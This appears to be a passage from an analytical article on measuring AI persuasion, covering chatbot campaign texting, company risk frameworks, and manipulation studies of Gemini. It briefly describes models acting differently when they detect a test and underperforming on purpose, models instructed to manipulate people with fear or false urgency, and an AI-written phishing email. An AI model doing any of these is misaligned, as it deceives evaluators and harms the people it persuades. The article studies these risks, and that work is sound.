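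The table shows how answers differed when the description mentioned a chatbot instead of a human, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Question | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | +0.02 | −0.03 |
| How acceptable the outreach is | −0.58 | −0.55 |
| Intention to avoid future campaign contact | +0.38 | +0.50 |
| Negative view of the organization | +0.55 | +0.48 |

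The differences in willingness could easily be due to chance, and the confidence intervals make a drop of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. Average willingness to talk to the human was also low, at 3.58 in the United States and 3.80 in Britain, both below the midpoint of 4. Disclosing the aim to persuade reduced willingness by 0.23 points in Britain and by 0.18 in the United States, where the drop was not statistically significant.

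Chatbots may appeal to some people whom canvassers struggle to reach. In Britain, the more participants said they avoided political conversations, the more willing they were to talk to the chatbot relative to the human. The American results pointed in the same direction but were not statistically significant.

The other three questions show a loss of trust that reply rates don't measure. A campaign might get as many conversations using AI as it would using volunteers and still lose the trust of people who notice the AI and never respond. Because 99 recipients stay silent for every one who replies, even a small loss of trust among them could outweigh the benefit of the conversations.

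That loss may be smaller in practice than in the experiment. Participants judged a description rather than a real message, and the message described always came from the opposing side on an issue they cared about. The voters texted in Wisconsin were supposed to be undecided.

Some of the annoyance also has nothing to do with AI. A voter in Ohio told NPR that she received up to five political texts a day and was "super, super annoyed" by them. She could not tell who was behind a message, whether or not an AI had personalized it. Two companies that sell conventional texting raised ethical objections and warned that a chatbot might give false information or say something horrific in a candidate's voice. These companies compete with the AI firms, but the risk is real, and it grows with the number of unsupervised conversations.

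### Why neither replies nor results settle the matter

A text can affect people who don't answer it. The average effect of a texting campaign is

average effect = share who reply × effect on those who reply + share who don't × effect on those who don't

Suppose the conversations in Wisconsin raised support for Taylor by 10 percentage points among the 10,000 people who replied, adding 1,000 supporters. If the first message alone raised support by 0.1 points among the other 1.09 million people, it would add another 1,090. If it annoyed them and lowered support by 0.1 points, the loss would be larger than the gain from the conversations.

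Experiments with ordinary texts show that a reply rate can fail to capture a text's main effect. Sweeney and Visnaw, in *Efficacy of Text Messaging in Activating Hard-to-Reach Voters*, tested whether a single text could get inactive voters to update their registration. In Ohio, 5% of those who received the text did so, compared with 4% of those who didn't, a statistically significant difference. In Rhode Island, the figures were at least 10% and 9%. Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds* describes a small effect on turnout too. These results don't show that a text can persuade anybody, because reminding people to complete a simple task is easier than changing their minds.

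The election result is no better as evidence. Taylor won easily, but she might have won just as easily without the chatbot, because the result also depended on her opponent, the national mood, and everything else both sides did. Comparing districts where campaigns used AI with districts where they did not has a similar problem, because campaigns may adopt new tools where they have more money or expect a close race.

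A campaign could find out more by choosing at random whom to text. Yet even a very large experiment could miss a strong effect if only 1% of people reply. Suppose a campaign texts half of 1.1 million voters, and conversations raise turnout by 10 percentage points among those who reply. Averaged across everyone who received a text, the increase is only 0.1 points, about the size of the standard error. The campaign would probably find no statistically significant effect and might wrongly conclude that the chatbot doesn't work.

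Researchers can solve this by randomizing after people reply. If 10,000 people replied, half would talk to the persuasive chatbot and half to one that discusses something unrelated to the election. The standard error of the estimated effect on turnout would be about 1 percentage point, so a 10-point effect would be obvious in public voting records. Ballots are secret, so measuring effects on vote choice would take a follow-up survey. Even if only a tenth of respondents answered it, the survey would probably detect a 10-point effect.

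## What assessments of AI persuasion measure, and what they could measure

AI companies and government institutes mostly test persuasion before a model's release or under laboratory conditions, so they can't observe how many people a model will reach. Their tests measure how persuasive a model is, and some also count how often it tries to persuade or manipulate.

### OpenAI's former persuasion category

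OpenAI used to track persuasion alongside dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, its rules for dealing with severe risks from its models, rated persuasion on a scale from low to critical. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi quotes the definition of the critical level, which a model would reach if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their interests. This threshold considered only how persuasive a model was, so a model that changed one mind in a hundred across millions of very cheap conversations would not have reached it.

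OpenAI dropped the persuasion category from the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The company now tracks a capability only if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks don't fit these criteria and that many need solutions from society as a whole. It would instead rely on its bans on political campaigning, lobbying and the manipulation of political views, and on investigations of misuse.

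OpenAI did not go through the criteria one by one, but persuasion seems to meet some of them. Experiments can measure it. A risk is "net new" if nobody could have caused the same outcome with the tools of 2021, at the same scale and for the same cost. A small group could hardly have held 10,000 individual conversations in three weeks without AI. The severity criterion is harder to meet, because although a manipulated election could have terrible consequences, many other people's decisions lie between a changed vote and thousands of deaths.

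Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a broader societal and regulatory issue, or deal with it through its existing usage rules. thezvi found OpenAI's argument unconvincing, because the need for a societal response doesn't relieve the company of its own responsibility. As a middle option, OpenAI could have put persuasion on the framework's list of "research categories", which covers risks that don't yet meet the criteria but need further study. It moved nuclear risks to that list but left persuasion off.

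OpenAI still acts on the framework. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, then an upcoming model. Under the 2025 rules, no persuasion result could have led to such an announcement.

### Google's manipulation threshold

Google, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own framework in September 2025. Version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps the threshold but calls it exploratory. A model reaches it if, over the course of interactions with people, it can systematically and substantially change their beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

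The definition combines potency with reach, because the scale of the harm depends on how many people the model influences. Google also considers reach when it decides whether a model above the threshold is safe enough to release. It can take into account how widely it plans to offer the model and whether other companies already offer similar ones. But a model of modest potency doesn't get to that stage, however many people will use it.

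Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how the company tested one model against the threshold. In the study, 421 people talked to a chatbot that Google had told to argue for a position and allowed to use manipulative techniques. Another 189 read flashcards with common arguments. Google then compared how many people in each group changed their beliefs, signed a petition or agreed to donate.

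Gemini 3 Pro did better than the flashcards on most measures, but not significantly better than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google concluded that the results were not near the level that would trigger an alert. It did not give that level in its account of the test, so outsiders can't judge how close the model came.

### The March 2026 study of manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) expanded this test to nine studies with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. The Google DeepMind researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro on public policy, investments and health supplements. They define manipulation as persuasion that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting facts.

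Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read cards that favoured one side. Another third talked to a model with a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. The rest talked to a model that had the same kind of goal but was told not to deceive them or invent information. Afterwards, everyone gave their opinion again and could take actions that seemed to have real consequences. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition and donate part of a $3 bonus. The charities were fictitious, which the researchers revealed at the end.

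The table shows statistically significant differences between the chatbots and the cards.

| Subject | Strengthened belief | Reversed belief | Petition or expert advice | Spending own bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both chatbots higher | Both chatbots higher | Both chatbots higher | None |
| Investments | Both higher, manipulative one highest | Both chatbots higher | None | Both chatbots higher |
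| Health supplements | Non-manipulative chatbot lower | Manipulative chatbot higher | None | None |

In the policy conversations, the model used at least one manipulative technique in 30.3% of its replies when it was instructed to, and in 8.8% when it was not, but it was not detectably more persuasive with the instructions. Counting manipulative replies is therefore a poor substitute for measuring what people do afterwards, although a company may want to prevent manipulation even when it fails to persuade.

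People changed their beliefs less often in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often in those where it maligned other groups or made the user doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations. For example, a model might appeal to guilt because someone is already resisting its arguments.

The results also varied by country. Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy and health, they were more likely to take the suggested actions even though their beliefs strengthened less often. Results from British survey participants may therefore not apply everywhere.

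Both Google tests differ from most experiments on political persuasion in what they measure. The control group read cards with one-sided arguments, so the comparison shows how much a conversation adds to the cards, not the full effect of the AI. The measure of reversed belief is also coarse, because it counts a move from 49 to 51 but not a move from 5 to 45.

### What the other tests add

The UK AI Security Institute's experiments make a more familiar comparison, between AI and human persuaders. In their first two studies comparing AI with experts, Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each human's effect separately, and none was larger than the AI's. The most persuasive human, a coached debater, moved people by an estimated 9.9 points, 4.0 points less than the AI. They also tested the effect of the AI's output rate within a conversation by slowing it down and shortening its messages.

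A model's willingness to persuade is separate from its ability. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, published by the research organization FAR.AI, reports how often models try to persuade when asked. In August 2025, four leading models nearly always tried on controversial and conspiratorial topics, and less often on clearly harmful ones. Later GPT and Claude models improved, while Gemini got worse.

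| Assessment | Potency | Attempts | Personal data varied | Output varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's test of Gemini 3 Pro | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| UK experiments, 2025 | Yes | No | Yes | Only through prompts |
| UK contest with experts, 2026 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| FAR.AI | No | Yes | No | No |

None of these tests measured exposure, and only one varied personal data. Akbulut and colleagues say they did not study highly personalized techniques, the exploitation of vulnerable people, or the use of AI to write material for influence campaigns.

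### Three readings of the personalization findings

The International AI Safety Report 2026 (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls the evidence on personalization mixed, citing some studies with gains of about 3 points and others with small or no gains. Akbulut and colleagues also describe the findings as conflicting, and suggest this is partly because studies define personalization differently. The UK AI Security Institute emphasizes information density more than personalization.

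The published results are mixed, but that word can make the evidence seem more evenly balanced than it is. Many of the studies that favour personalization are small, rely on people's ratings of messages, or lack a good generic message for comparison. The largest set of experiments measured opinions and found a gain of 0.43 points from personalization.

Those experiments suggest that profiles like the ones they used add little to a conversation with a model that is already persuasive. They don't show that microtargeting doesn't work, because they tested personalization instead. Tappin's team got a large gain from microtargeting by choosing ads according to a single characteristic, at least for one policy.

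Concluding that personal data are not a risk would be even more misleading, because the experiments tested only whether data make an argument more convincing. Campaigns also use data to decide whom to contact, and criminals use them to choose and deceive victims. Bengio and colleagues reproduce a phishing email that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote from an AI-made profile of its target. The email praised the target's recent paper and offered a research collaboration. An experiment on political opinions can't measure the danger of such an email, which only needs to get someone to click on a link.

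A larger audience multiplies the effect of the whole message, including any small gain from personalization. That gain can become large at scale, but profiles like those in the experiments would still add only about 5% to the total effect, however many people a chatbot talks to.

Akbulut and colleagues use the argument about scale differently, to explain why they measure minor harms to individuals, which could add up across a society. This is reasonable as long as the model reaches many people and its effects don't cancel out, as they might if opposing campaigns use similar chatbots on the same voters.

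### What to measure, and when

Measuring how persuasive a model is before release gives a company time to add safeguards or delay the model. The company can't take back a model that people have already downloaded. Persuasiveness is also hard to predict without a test. One update to GPT-4o raised its persuasive effect by 3.5 points, and a prompt that made some models more persuasive nearly halved GPT-5's effect.

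Tests with human participants take time, and companies now release new models every few weeks. A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers both this problem and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Persuasion tests need a similar check, because a model that detects signs of a study may argue more cautiously with a research participant than it would for a real campaign.

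People who think volume is the main danger would rather measure cost and output rate. Google already does something similar for cyberattacks. Its experts studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the past 15 years, estimated the cost of each step and judged how much of that step AI could automate. Researchers could do the same for the steps of an influence campaign, such as studying the audience, writing messages, running accounts and answering replies. This would show which steps AI makes cheaper and which still limit the campaign. It might also prevent false alarms, since cheaper text saves little when nearly all the cost of a conversation comes from finding someone to talk to.

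Exposure after release is closer to what matters for society. Bengio and colleagues report that AI companies investigating influence operations found little evidence that people had widely shared the operations' content. They also report that only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media was AI-generated. Tests before release could not have produced these findings, which fit Tappin's argument that differences in reach matter more than differences in persuasiveness.

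However, data on exposure arrive after people have seen the messages, and they omit whatever investigators don't detect. The 1% is a share of flagged content, not of views, and data on public posts don't cover private conversations with chatbots. To measure exposure properly, AI companies and platforms would have to report how many different people had political conversations or saw campaign content, and how often.

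The best argument for usage rules is that the same ability can do good or harm. A model that can talk people out of a conspiracy theory can probably talk others into one, and a threshold for persuasive ability treats both uses alike. A usage rule can forbid secret manipulation and still allow a charity to ask for donations. Persuasion is also a normal part of democracy, so regulating who uses AI for it, and how, may be more sensible than restricting every persuasive model.

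Usage rules work only if a company can detect violations, and they can't control someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer. Testing is still necessary even with rules in place. If a new model is twice as persuasive as the last, each violation may do twice as much damage, and the company should probably enforce its rules more strictly. OpenAI could have kept measuring persuasion while relying on usage rules to manage it.

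### Whether volume belongs to the model

A model's design affects how fast it writes, how much computing power it needs and how often its drafts are usable. But the number of conversations a campaign holds also depends on decisions outside the model. In simplified form,

conversations held = the smallest of what the budget buys, what the provider allows and how many people reply

Suppose a campaign spends $10,000 on a model at 9 cents per conversation, enough for about 111,000 conversations. The provider limits its account to 50,000, and 10,000 voters reply, so the campaign will hold 10,000 conversations. Halving the price or removing the provider's limit would not increase that number, but a better way of getting replies could increase it substantially.

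Volume therefore depends on a model's price, the conditions of access and the platform that carries the messages, as well as on the model itself. If the owner changes the price, volume can go from low to high within a day, even though the model is the same. A company can report a model's output rates and costs before release, but it can't give a single figure for volume that will stay accurate.

Potency also depends partly on such decisions. In the contest with experts, the slowed-down AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the same models without limits. A provider could thus make a model less persuasive by restricting the length of its political messages, without retraining it. This is a reason to test products as people will use them, as well as models at their most capable.

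### A test that separates the dimensions

One experiment could measure the effects of personal data, the amount of text the model writes and people's freedom to leave. Researchers would randomly assign participants to five groups and pay them to answer questions about a policy before and after a conversation. Four groups would talk to the same model with the same goal. The model would receive a profile of each participant in two of these groups, and it would be limited to about 50 words per message in one group with profiles and one without. Researchers would add no artificial delays, so the groups would differ in the amount of text but not in waiting time. The fifth group would be a control and discuss something unrelated to politics.

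Participants in another group would receive the same fee for answering the questions, but the conversation would be optional and unpaid, and they could leave at any time. The model would have a profile for half of them and no limit on message length. The researchers would survey everyone in the group, including those who left immediately, because those who stayed would be unusually interested in the subject.

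| Comparison | Unit | What a clear positive difference would show |
|---|---|---|
| Paid conversations minus control | Points per person assigned | The model is persuasive |
| Profile minus no profile | Points per paid conversation | Personal data make it more persuasive |
| Unlimited minus limited output | Points per paid conversation | Writing more makes it more persuasive |
| Gain from a profile with limited output minus gain with unlimited output | Points per paid conversation | Profiles matter more when the model can write little |
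| Profile minus no profile, among people free to leave | Share who stay, and points per person invited | Personal data hold attention or raise the total effect |

Suppose the results looked like this, in points compared with the control group:

| Group | No profile | Profile | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited output | 8.0 | 9.0 | 1.0 |
| Unlimited output | 12.0 | 12.2 | 0.2 |
| Free to leave, per person invited | 3.6 | 4.4 | 0.8 |

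On average, unlimited output would add 3.6 points to the effect of paid conversations, and a profile would add 0.6. The profile would help mainly when the model could write only a little. The last row assumes that 30% of people stay to talk without a profile and 36% with one, that those who stay are persuaded as much as paid participants, and that the others aren't persuaded. The profile would then add 0.8 points per person invited, mostly by keeping more people in the conversation. A standard experiment with paid conversations would miss most of this gain.

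The number of participants depends on the size of the difference that the researchers want to detect. To have an 80% chance of finding a difference between two equal groups, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, they need

people per group = 15.7 × (standard deviation of answers ÷ difference)²

In the 2025 experiments, people's final answers had a standard deviation of about 16 points after allowing for their first answers. Detecting a half-point gain from personal data therefore takes 15.7 × (16 ÷ 0.5)², or about 16,000 people with profiles and 16,000 without. Doubling the effect cuts the required sample to a quarter, so detecting an effect of 4.2 points, like that of the limits on AI in the contest with experts, takes only about 230 people per group.

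The contest with experts shows what smaller samples can detect. With roughly 1,000 conversations per group of human persuaders, the margin of error on AI's lead was about 1.5 points. A study of that size can reliably detect a difference of about 2 points. If Google's study had measured average opinion on a 0–100 scale with the same standard deviation, its 610 participants would have been enough to detect a difference of about 4 points.

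Researchers could split the 32,000 people among the four paid AI groups, with 8,000 in each, because every conversation counts towards both the comparison of profiles and the comparison of output. At about $2.40 per conversation, the price implied by Chen and colleagues' costs on Prolific, the study would cost roughly $77,000. But showing that a profile's gain differs by half a point between limited and unlimited output would take about 128,000 people, more than the number of active Prolific users in the United States. Researchers could reduce that number by having each person discuss several issues. If they found no significant gain, they would still need to check whether the confidence interval ruled out half a point.

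This experiment varies how much the AI writes to each person, not how many people a campaign reaches. To test volume, researchers could give campaigns equal budgets in randomly chosen districts, let some of the campaigns use AI, and survey voters throughout each district. They would then measure the change in average opinion per dollar, which would reflect price, access and people's willingness to reply.

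### Strong effects on a vulnerable few

Even a precise average can hide harm. A profile might move everyone 0.43 points further, or it might move 1% of people 43 points further and leave the rest unaffected. The average is the same, but the second result would be much more alarming.

Researchers can look for such cases by comparing how widely people's answers vary. In the second case, the standard deviation would rise from 16 to about 16.6 points. A study with 16,000 people per group would probably detect this, but one with 200 would not. A wider spread wouldn't identify the people at risk, though, and it could have other causes.

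Assessments usually compare known subgroups. Hackenburg and colleagues divided people in 14 ways, by demographic, political and psychological characteristics, which gave 49 subgroups. AI's lead over humans ranged from 3.3 to 9.0 points and was statistically significant in 45 of the 49 subgroups. The lead was larger among people who initially agreed less with the stance and among those who knew less about the issue (7.0 points for people with fairly low knowledge and 5.4 for those with fairly high knowledge).

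These results make it less likely that AI's lead depends on a small part of the population. But they compare AI with humans rather than personalized with generic messages, and the subgroups are broad. People who are in a mental health crisis, or who have relied on one chatbot for company for a year, may be too rare in such a sample to visibly affect the results, or may not take part.

Bengio and colleagues report evidence that people who use AI for longer and in more personal ways are more likely to find its content persuasive. They also describe users who became emotionally dependent on chatbots, developed delusions or took their own lives after long interactions, although investigations into these cases were still under way. An average from nine-minute conversations with strangers can't show that serious harm from AI is rare, though these cases don't show how often it happens.

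Recruiting vulnerable people directly would make their responses much easier to measure. Detecting a 5-point gain from personal data takes about 320 people in total. If only 1% of the population belongs to the group of interest, a random sample would need about 32,000 people to include 320 from that group. Researchers could instead recruit 320 heavy users of companion chatbots and compare their results with those of other people.

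Researchers could not ethically test whether a chatbot can push people into dangerous decisions, but they could use harmless requests, such as choosing between two charities, and exclude anyone in immediate danger. For the most serious harms, evidence will have to come from companies' records, reports by users and their families, and investigations of individual cases.
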